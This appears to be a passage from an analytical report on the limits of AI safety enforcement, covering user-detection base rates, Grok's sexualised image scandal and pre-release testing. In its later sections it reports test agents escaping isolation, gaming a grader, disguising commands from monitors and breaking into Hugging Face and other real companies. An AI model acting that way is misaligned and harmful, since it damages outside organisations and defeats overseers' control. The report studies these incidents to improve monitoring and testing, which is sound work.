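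AI makes this problem worse partly because it speeds up attacks. An investigator who took a week could still interrupt a team of hackers who needed weeks to work through a victim's network. AI agents did nearly all the work in the 34-hour token theft, and few investigations finish that quickly.

### The base-rate problem

Developers could catch more dangerous users by flagging more accounts, but dangerous users are so rare that even a detector with a low error rate produces mostly false alarms.

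If a service has 100 million accounts and 10,000 of them are dangerous, a detector that finds 90% of the dangerous accounts will catch 9,000 and miss 1,000. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless accounts, it will flag about 100,000 of them, so only about one flagged account in twelve will be dangerous.

In general, if a proportion *b* of accounts are dangerous, and the detector flags a proportion *s* of those and *f* of the rest, the share of flags that are correct is *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*). When *b* is tiny, *f* must be tiny too, or false alarms will far outnumber correct flags. If only 1,000 of the accounts were dangerous, one in 112 of the same detector's flags would be correct. People about to commit a mass shooting are surely rarer than that.

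The developer can adjust the detector to flag more or fewer accounts. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Setting | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 50%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 5,000 | 10,000 | 33% |
| Finds 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 1,000 | 100,000 | 8% |
| Finds 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1% |

Moving from the first setting to the second catches 4,000 more dangerous accounts but adds 90,000 false alarms, or about 22 for each extra account caught. Moving from the second to the third catches only 900 more and adds 1,000 false alarms for each. At every setting, a developer still has to worry about missed accounts, false alarms, or both.

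This is why a person usually looks at a flagged account before anyone calls the police. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the dangerous accounts that reach them and mistake 5% of the harmless ones for dangerous. Starting from the middle setting, they would refer 8,100 dangerous users and 5,000 harmless ones. Most referrals would then be correct, which is a large improvement. But the reviewers would also let 900 dangerous users go, in addition to the 1,000 the software missed, for a total of 1,900. The Tumbler Ridge account was missed at the review stage, because OpenAI's software caught it but its reviewers didn't refer it.

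Reviewing 109,000 flagged accounts at ten minutes each would also keep about ten people busy for a year. A large company can afford to do that once. But if the detector produces 100,000 new false alarms every week, the company needs more than 400 full-time reviewers, who will each spend most of the day reading the private conversations of harmless people.

### Privacy and wrongful action

Enforcement after release can harm people who pose no threat. Someone with unwanted violent thoughts may find it easier to describe them to a chatbot than to a doctor. If people believe that an employee will read the conversation and might call the police, some will stop describing such thoughts, and the developer will lose both the warning and the chance to suggest help. A visit from armed officers can also go badly for someone in a mental health crisis.

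A mistaken ban does less damage than a mistaken referral to the police and is easier to reverse. Anthropic restored 42,000 accounts on appeal in the first half of 2026, whereas nobody can undo a police visit. It therefore makes sense to require more evidence for a referral than for a ban, as OpenAI did in June 2025. But OpenAI set the two thresholds too far apart. It could find a user worrying enough to ban and still have far less evidence than it required to tell anyone about her.

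Developers could fill that gap with milder measures, such as a pause or a review of the conversation by a mental health specialist. These measures don't require the company to be sure that a user will commit a crime. OpenAI says such specialists now help it assess difficult cases.

Privacy can also protect a company from scrutiny. British Columbia's attorney general said that OpenAI refused to share the shooter's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). OpenAI then cited provincial privacy law, among other reasons, when it asked the U.S. federal court to keep the logs sealed. The judge found that no person or body in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest, and that the province itself opposed sealing (The Canadian Press, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*). She withheld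 only narrow parts, such as advice on making weapons. OpenAI may have been sincerely concerned about setting a precedent for other users' conversations. Still, the public had to wait ten months, and rely on a lawsuit, to see much of the evidence needed to judge the company's decision.

### Where banned users go

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), as reposted by The AI Brief, says that the company may close a banned user's other accounts and try to stop new ones. To do this, a developer has to link accounts to a person. It can compare payment details, devices, network addresses and writing habits, but a determined user can change most of these. Requiring every user to show an identity document would work better, but it would also create a database linking hundreds of millions of people's names to their private conversations in order to catch a very small number of users.

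A ban can make a returning user harder to detect. The new account has no history, so a reviewer who sees one worrying message there doesn't know about the hundreds on the old account. The user has also learned roughly what triggers a ban. OpenAI still had reason to close the June account, since leaving it open would have meant serving someone it considered a risk. But closing it without a referral removed the account that OpenAI knew to watch, and didn't otherwise change the user's situation.

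A company can't monitor users after they move to another company's product. OpenAI disputes the plaintiffs' claim that its updates in autumn 2025 made violent content easier to get. It says that after several cautious answers, the shooter complained about the new model and said she would use other AI tools. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). OpenAI treats this as evidence that its safeguards worked, but its logs can't show whether another company's product gave her what ChatGPT wouldn't. If a user moves to an open-weight model on a home computer, no company has logs of that use.

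Criminals can also buy access. Anthropic describes brokers who sell stolen keys to resellers, who replace each key when it stops working, so a ban only briefly interrupts the resellers' customers. One Russian-speaking group had automated its attacks to switch to a victim's keys when it stole them. Banning such a group's own accounts may achieve very little unless the developer also helps its customers protect their keys.

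### The missing miss rate

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes an estimate of how many dangerous users it fails to detect. OpenAI said that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but it gave no breakdown (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026) and no baseline (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). Two hundred referrals in three months is a little over two a day, for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the number is low because credible threats are rare, because the software misses most of them, or because reviewers still set a high bar.

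Anthropic has disclosed less. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) counts two cases within six weeks in which the company reported a user to the police, and finds no published threshold for either.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of child abuse material to the US clearing house in the first half of 2026. An abusive image is itself evidence of a crime, and software can match it against a database if it has already been catalogued. A violent message is at most a hint of a crime that hasn't happened, and most people who write one will never commit it. OpenAI can count its reports of both, but it can be fairly sure which decisions are correct only for catalogued images.

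This makes a miss rate hard to measure, even for a company that wants to. In the example of 100 million accounts, the 1,000 missed users make up about 1 in 100,000 of the unflagged accounts. Reviewers who sampled at random would have to read about 300,000 people's conversations for a 95% chance of finding at least one missed user.

A cheaper method is to plant test accounts. Experts on violence could pose as dangerous users for several weeks, and the company could report how many of them its software flagged and how many its reviewers would have referred. This would test the reviewers as well as the software without invading anyone's privacy. But the testers can only act out patterns they have thought of, which is also a limitation of testing before release.

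Real cases can fill part of that gap. When the police find that an attacker used a chatbot, the developer can check whether it had flagged that person beforehand. Suppose 50 such cases come to light over a few years, and the developer had flagged the attacker in 30 of them. Its detection rate for people who go on to attack would be about 60%, with a plausible range from 46% to 72%. This rough estimate would leave out attackers whose chats the police never examined. But it would let the developer compare its decisions with what people actually did, and separate the attackers its software missed from those its reviewers considered and let go.

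According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. Another total of referrals would show how busy its reviewers had been. To judge how well they had done, readers would also need to know how many accounts they reviewed but did not refer, how long each decision took, and how many of the people they did not refer were later involved in violence.

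## What happened when Grok's image editing was restricted only after release?

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had to pick out one dangerous user among hundreds of millions. In the winter of 2025–26, xAI instead faced huge numbers of people misusing its chatbot, Grok, in the same way, largely in public. They had it alter photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis, in underwear or in sexual poses. xAI restricted the tool in stages while reporters and researchers kept testing it, so the effect of each restriction is unusually well documented.

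### The release and the flood

xAI and the social network X belong to the same group of companies. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), an investigation under Canada's privacy law, describes three ways to use Grok. Anyone on X can mention the @Grok account in a public thread, and the account posts its answer there for everyone to see. X also has a private Grok chat, and xAI runs a separate Grok app and website. A patch to one of these doesn't automatically apply to the others.

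From about April 2025, the @Grok account could edit images. In July xAI introduced a new image model, Grok Imagine, that kept people's faces more recognisable. On 23 and 24 December xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those other people had posted. The button opened the Grok website, where the user could alter the picture and post the result on X.

So the ability was months old, and the December release mainly made it easier to use. The rush came about a week later, and Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, trace it to 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. The @Grok account had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days. It posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine, a fourteenfold rise. These counts leave out images that people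 made on the website and kept to themselves, so they don't measure the button's full effect, but they suggest that Musk's publicity mattered a great deal.

X and xAI told the commissioner that they became aware of the problem on 28 December. X started its crisis protocol that day, and both companies began searching for offending images. The @Grok account posted an apology for an image of two girls who appeared to be between 12 and 16. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that by 3 January the account had also acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" and said that urgent fixes were under way. The first technical restriction came on 8 January.

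### What each patch changed

On 9 January, according to Futurism (2026), X limited image generation through the @Grok account to paying subscribers. PBS reported that X said it did this to hold people to account if they used the tool to break the law or its policies. But Futurism pointed out that subscribers could still use the tool to undress strangers, and that the Grok website still let anyone do so for free.

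xAI told the commissioner that on 8 January it also blocked the @Grok account from fulfilling requests for sexualised images of identifiable people. Futurism's account suggests that the block leaked, but it may have done some good. The commissioner cites samples collected by the non-profit AI Forensics. Over half of Grok's images from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal clothing, compared with close to 10% by 13–14 January. A limit to subscribers would cut the number of images, but there is no obvious reason why it would change the mix so much. The block probably deserves some of the credit, though the craze may also have been fading.

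On 14 January X announced wider restrictions in a statement quoted by DW. Nobody, including subscribers, could use the @Grok account to edit pictures to show real people in revealing clothing. X also blocked users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear, through either the account or the private chat, but only in places where such images are illegal.

The announcement left out Grok's separate app and website. WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed* reports that WIRED staff, researchers and other journalists still produced "undressed" images there in tests. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's public account now largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

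xAI gave the commissioner a different account, in which it had extended its block to the private chat, the app and the website on 14 January, for all users. If it did, the block on the app and website worked badly.

Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reports that a journalist at The Verge later found Grok would still remove clothing from photographs of him, for free, in the app, in the private chat and on the website. xAI may have built its filter around the complaints it had received, most of which concerned women.

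In March, X told the commissioner that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. X didn't give the baseline for that reduction, and xAI gave no figures for the app and website. By June, xAI had stopped free users from making images in the main image section of the app and website, and limited what they could make in the chat section. It had also improved its detection of minors and of requests to remove or change clothing.

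The most recent check is WIRED's, from June 2026. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that WIRED found dozens of sexualised *deepfakes* (realistic AI-made images or videos of real people) still available on Grok's website, depicting celebrities and an American congresswoman. Users were getting past the restrictions by describing scenes indirectly, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), and some of the material disappeared after WIRED asked about it. Because WIRED looked for images that people had already made, its check shows that the safeguards sometimes failed but not how often, and it can't be compared directly with the January tests.

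The commissioner wasn't satisfied either, and recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine until they could prove their safeguards worked. They refused, but promised independent audits and quarterly reports with statistics, which should eventually provide the missing numbers.

### How many images were there?

The best-known estimate of how many sexualised images Grok posted comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) explains that the centre took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok posted publicly between 29 December and 8 January, and used AI to help classify them. The centre classed 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised, and 101 of those as likely to show children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions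 of sexualized images*. Each sampled image represents about 231 posted ones, so the estimated totals are about 3.0 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 likely to show children.

Sampling error has little effect on the first total, which could be off by about 30,000 either way. The total for children rests on far fewer images, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Labelling errors could matter more. If an AI system wrongly marked one image in 1,000 as a sexualised image of a child, it would add 20 false cases to a sample of this size, unless a person caught them. The system could also miss real cases.

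The definition of "sexualised" matters most. The centre counted any image of a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. If a woman asked for a picture of herself on a beach, the result could therefore count. An unknown share of the sexualised images in the centre's estimate were made with the subject's consent or showed nobody real, although MLex called them all deepfakes in its headline.

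The New York Times made a separate estimate of 1.8 million, which Conger and colleagues describe as conservative. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images, one to identify images containing women and the other to classify images as sexual or not. People then checked a selection by hand.

| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Conger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December–8 January | 31 December–8 January |
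| Images Grok posted | 4.6 million | 4.4 million |
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000, from 1–7 January |
| People included | Men, women and children | Women |
| Sexualised share | 65% | At least 41% |
| Estimated total | 3.0 million | 1.8 million |

The two totals are closer than they seem. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that almost two million of the images in the centre's estimate showed women, which is close to the newspaper's figure, though the centre's estimate covers two more days. Neither estimate includes images that people made but never posted.

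The 11 days covered by the centre's estimate began the day after X and xAI say they learned of the problem and ended on the day of the first restriction. Nearly all of the estimated three million images therefore appeared while the companies knew about the problem and everyone could still use the tool.

### The Reuters retest

Nine reporters tested the January restrictions for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), and the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the details. The reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, gave the Grok chatbot photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed. They made up a story for each picture, saying the person was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not agreed to the change, and asked for a sexually provocative or humiliating version. They didn't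 ask for full nudity or sex acts.

Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had warned that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the image to degrade the person. One reporter said that a colleague had been abused as a child, and later that the colleague had seen the pictures and was crying, but Grok kept making more.

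On 27 and 28 January, after Reuters had asked xAI for comment, its reporters tried 43 more prompts and got sexualised images from 29. The share of prompts that worked had fallen from 82% to 67%, but with so few prompts the drop could easily be chance. xAI didn't say whether it had changed anything between the two rounds, and repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

Grok sometimes failed to produce the requested image, but it rarely refused outright. Of the 24 prompts that failed, only seven got a message describing the request as inappropriate. The rest got no response, a generic error or a picture of somebody else, so some may have failed for reasons unrelated to safety.

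Reuters also gave the same or nearly the same prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Alphabet's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined to produce any images. Their refusals show that current technology can recognise such requests, though these prompts were easy to recognise because they stated that the person hadn't consented.

### What xAI checked before launch

xAI had done some review. It had written a privacy impact assessment of Grok, which is an analysis of how a product could harm people through the use of their personal information. The assessment recognised that someone might use Grok to make photorealistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. But xAI considered even the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk, given its safeguards.

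Those safeguards included filters that looked for words such as "child" and databases of known child abuse images. The databases are no help against an image Grok has just created. xAI also limited how much people could do without logging in, so that misuse was more likely to come from an account it could shut off. In effect, its review had identified the harm but left much of it to be handled by enforcement after release.

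xAI did not assess the @Grok account separately. It told the commissioner that the account was only another way to reach features that already existed. That was true of the software, but the account also posted every image in public, often in the same thread as the person in the photograph. X had assessed an earlier image model but didn't update that assessment to cover Grok Imagine until March 2026. The commissioner's account of the companies' safeguards mentions no trial in which testers tried to misuse the editing button before its launch.

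Other documents suggest how xAI approached safety in general. The company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, which an Anthropic researcher called "reckless" (Fortune, 2025). The report came more than a month later (The Verge). Grok's published system prompt included an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a person was underage. Virginia quotes these passages in a lawsuit covered in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026).

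Much less is certain about xAI's safety staff. Fortune (2026) reported that co-founder Jimmy Ba led research and safety until he left in February 2026. An organisation chart that Musk published that month showed no safety team, according to *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that the company fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026).

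Unnamed insiders told the Washington Post that xAI's AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, compared with several dozen at OpenAI and other rivals. Outlets repeat the xAI figure more often than any other. heise online's *Media report*, which summarises the story, adds that safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could be used to make sexual images of children or celebrities. Another anonymous former employee quoted by The Decoder said there was "zero safety whatsoever" at xAI.

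That last claim can't be literally true, since xAI had filters and a usage policy. A team of two or three people is more plausible, though that count may leave out moderators and the safety staff at X. If the count is roughly right, xAI would have struggled to test each new feature on each of its products, whatever its managers wanted.

### Acting against users

xAI and X blame the people who typed the requests. They told the commissioner that "users bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate" and that neither company had ever intended Grok to make sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people. In their account, "adversarial users" got around the safeguards with harmless-looking words.

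Under X's policy in January, anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face "the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", TechSpot reported. The consequences X listed were removal, permanent suspension and cooperation with the police. xAI went further with at least one user, a man it sued in July for using Grok to generate sexualised images of adults and children, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. After Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November, xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, again said that it had acted promptly against "bad actors" and that offenders should face prosecution.

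Punishing offenders has serious weaknesses as the main defence, though it is reasonable and someone who asks for an abusive image of a child certainly deserves much of the blame. Punishment covers only illegal content, and a bikini picture made to humiliate a colleague is legal in some places. It also depends on finding the offenders. By 6 March X had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada, and xAI said it had no reliable way to count such images on its app and website. Reviewing the three million images in the centre's estimate at 30 seconds each would take one moderator about 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work.

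Even perfect enforcement against users would have come after publication, because the @Grok account posted its images immediately. The person in the photograph, her friends and her employer could all see the edited image before anyone reported it.

### Would a review have caught it?

A competent test would almost certainly have found the problem, because the harm was already familiar. Conger and colleagues mention a forum for sexual deepfakes that hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok's explicit output was in the news by August 2025, when Adarsh (2025) described the "spicy" mode of its video generator in *Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Feature lets you Generate Sexually Explicit Images*. Tangermann writes in *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users* that former xAI workers had also reported seeing AI-generated child abuse material on the company's systems.

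The fault was also easy to test for. A failure that happens once in 100,000 requests can go unnoticed in thousands of tests, but Grok was still failing about two-thirds of the time in late January, after two rounds of patches. Even if only half of such requests had worked in December, a tester who tried five would have had a 97% chance of seeing at least one succeed. Testers could have found the main fault with undisguised requests, though some misuse would still have followed because they would not have thought of every disguised wording that users later invented.

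The commissioner similarly found that the companies could likely have prevented the harm by building in strong safeguards before launch, at comparable cost, while still offering an image editor. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, is also investigating X.

It is less clear that xAI would have acted on the result. Virginia alleges that for Musk's companies "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature", and xAI had advertised Grok from the start as willing to answer "spicy" questions that other chatbots reject. If the reports of internal warnings are accurate, managers had already heard about the risk and launched anyway. Another test result might have persuaded them, because images are harder to dismiss than a prediction, but that would have made a difference only if someone had the authority to stop the launch.

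A test before release would also have needed a rule that covered these images. xAI's usage policy banned the sexualisation of children and "depicting likeness of persons in a pornographic manner". A tester who applied that policy strictly would have failed Grok for sexualised images of children, but might have passed a picture of a stranger in a bikini, because it isn't pornography. X publicly banned using the @Grok account to edit real people into revealing clothing only on 14 January, after the account had posted millions of images.

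## Can testing before release itself cause harm?

Testing Grok's image editor before launch would have put nobody at risk, since testers could have used photographs of themselves. Testing whether a model can break into computer systems is more dangerous, because the developer has to let it try. In 2026, models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of real organisations.

Neither pre-release review nor reactive enforcement is designed to prevent harm that a model does before release. A launch decision controls when the public gets a model, and a usage policy binds customers, so both may miss a model that is still in training, under test or used only by staff. A model that the company never plans to release will never face a launch decision. OpenAI narrowed this gap by requiring Astra to pass alignment tests before wide internal use, but a model can do damage before staff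 start using it.

### METR's warning

In January 2025, the research organisation METR compared the usual approach to AI safety with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Such tests suit products that mainly endanger the people who use them, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company that built it.

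A test just before launch comes too late for dangers that can arise earlier. Thieves could steal the model's weights, and employees could misuse the model in secret. The model could also pursue a goal that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights out of the company, and METR warned that this could happen even during training. Theft is especially hard to guard against because thieves could still steal the weights after the company withdraws the model from customers and staff.

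METR still considered pre-release tests necessary, but it also wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities earlier, before widespread internal use at the latest, and to forecast a model's abilities before training it. It recommended stronger security for model weights and better monitoring of models inside the company. It also asked developers to disclose dangerous abilities, publish their policies for deciding when to build more powerful models, and protect whistleblowers.

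These measures depend on one another. A model tested earlier has probably had less safety training, so testing earlier without better monitoring could make an accident more likely.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that asks a model to exploit a specified software flaw and retrieve a hidden string. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company used the test to measure its models' hacking ability and decide what safeguards they would need before release. It had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models tested, but most of the trouble came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

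The models ran as agents that were supposed to have no contact with one another or with the internet. They reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in a shared internal service that supplied them with software, and they used the same service to leave messages for one another. On 10 July, an agent found exposed login credentials for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into the platform's production systems, where they obtained more credentials and copied four private code repositories.

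California's attorney general says the attack lasted about two and a half days. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, counts about four and a half days and 17,600 actions. The longer figure probably includes earlier steps.

Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July, when agents were attacking OpenAI's own network. OpenAI says its investigators then contacted Hugging Face about the exposed credentials and concluded on 20 July that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible. California says OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Either way, OpenAI didn't know what its agents had done until about a week after the attack ended.

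Its staff had seen earlier signs of trouble:

| Date | What OpenAI staff found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using a message board, and there was forbidden internet access | Leaders handling the July outage were still unaware of the board |
| 27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym test were exchanging messages and probing the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
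| 5 July | Someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the shared service, which had crashed | Staff took it offline and fixed the known flaws, and testing resumed on 7 July |

The decision to resume is the hardest to defend. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, but agents had already found a flaw unknown to the software's maker, so OpenAI had reason to expect they might find another. They found one within about a day. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have led it to act sooner.

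### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at the company and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

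The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Some ExploitGym tasks were impossible by mistake because nobody could exploit the specified flaw. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks, but they believed the grader would also check how they got them.

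OpenAI first reported that the models broke into Hugging Face to get test solutions, but METR concluded that the models' main motive seemed to be learning how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how flags were obtained, so the models could have submitted theirs days earlier and passed.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, while some refused. One agent stopped to consider whether to run code on Hugging Face's servers, then continued after another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. A test that ran one agent at a time would not have revealed this weakness.

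METR's investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July and excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR says it knows of no important redaction that its report doesn't mention. The researchers had to use AI agents for much of the reading, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. The public therefore has fairly good independent evidence about what the agents under investigation did, but depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of why the company took so long to notice.

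METR has since asked for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases of agents from major developers defying users' intentions, escaping tests or faking results. But outside access doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. When METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, it could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR, 2026).

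### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. The search began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April, among 141,006 test runs. In August it found a fourth, from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside company. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, so Claude didn't need to break out as OpenAI's agents had. Each copy of Claude worked alone.

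| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that its target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, in four separate runs | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
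| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic judged the first three cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It based this judgment largely on the models' written reasoning, which often described the real internet as part of the exercise.

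Anthropic revised its view in September after a fuller assessment. It still thought that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but it now also blamed the models' recklessness in pursuing the task and their "biased reasoning", meaning that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

The best evidence for this comes from experiments on Mythos 5. Researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, then restarted the model partway through the attack. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped the attack only when the evidence was unambiguous. When other copies of Mythos 5 were shown the same outputs without the preceding history, they were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. So the model could recognise the evidence but tended to explain it away while it had a task to finish.

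One of Anthropic's more hopeful observations in July was that its newest model was the one that stopped by itself. But when researchers reran that model from points in its transcript during the experiments, it usually continued the attack, so the original outcome may have been luck.

Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed the risk of misbehaviour this serious. Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the exercise's limits. It has now added such a test. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, versus roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

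Better isolation won't make every test safe, because some tests need the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate cybersecurity test, and the model took unauthorised actions there too, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### California's lawsuit

Fifteen US states demanded an explanation from OpenAI in early August, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). California sued the company on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it kept such tests under strict control.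 The state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of putting growth before safety.

California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other cases from the complaint, including agents taking data from Australian government websites. OpenAI has reportedly warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems, and the state says some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

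The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a loss of control and how many tests OpenAI ran. It could include serious break-ins and agents that merely opened a forbidden web page. California says it can't provide these details because OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents.

California argues that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke unfair competition law. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants a court order against the company and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. No court has ruled on the claims.

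OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". It cited its technical report, the independent investigation, its warnings to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards. The company has a point about the rest of the industry. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX Super Intelligence of similar failures.

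But other companies' failures don't show that OpenAI was careful. Its own timeline supports California's claim that the attack was foreseeable, at least after 5 July. The timeline gives less support to the claim that OpenAI *knowingly* put the public at risk, because the company says the leaders handling the July outage did not understand what the agents' messages meant.

### How to run a dangerous test

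Removing a model's safeguards can make a hacking test much more dangerous. OpenAI later found that its normal ChatGPT setup and instructions could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the ExploitGym test. But keeping every safeguard on could defeat the purpose of testing.

Live monitoring interferes much less with the measurement. A separate program can watch an agent attack its assigned target and step in only if the agent goes beyond that target. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of many models in training and most of its internal coding agents, but not the agents in these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. This estimate may be optimistic because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight.

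Monitors that rely on a model's reasoning can also inherit its mistakes. Anthropic found that one new set of monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour. At OpenAI, agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. Developers should therefore also check network traffic, which can show that an agent has reached a real company even when its reasoning is mistaken or its commands are disguised.

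Someone also has to act on the alarm. OpenAI's staff received one on 27 June and let the test continue. Under the company's new rules, responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a sensible default, because pausing needlessly delays some research, while continuing by mistake may harm people outside the company.

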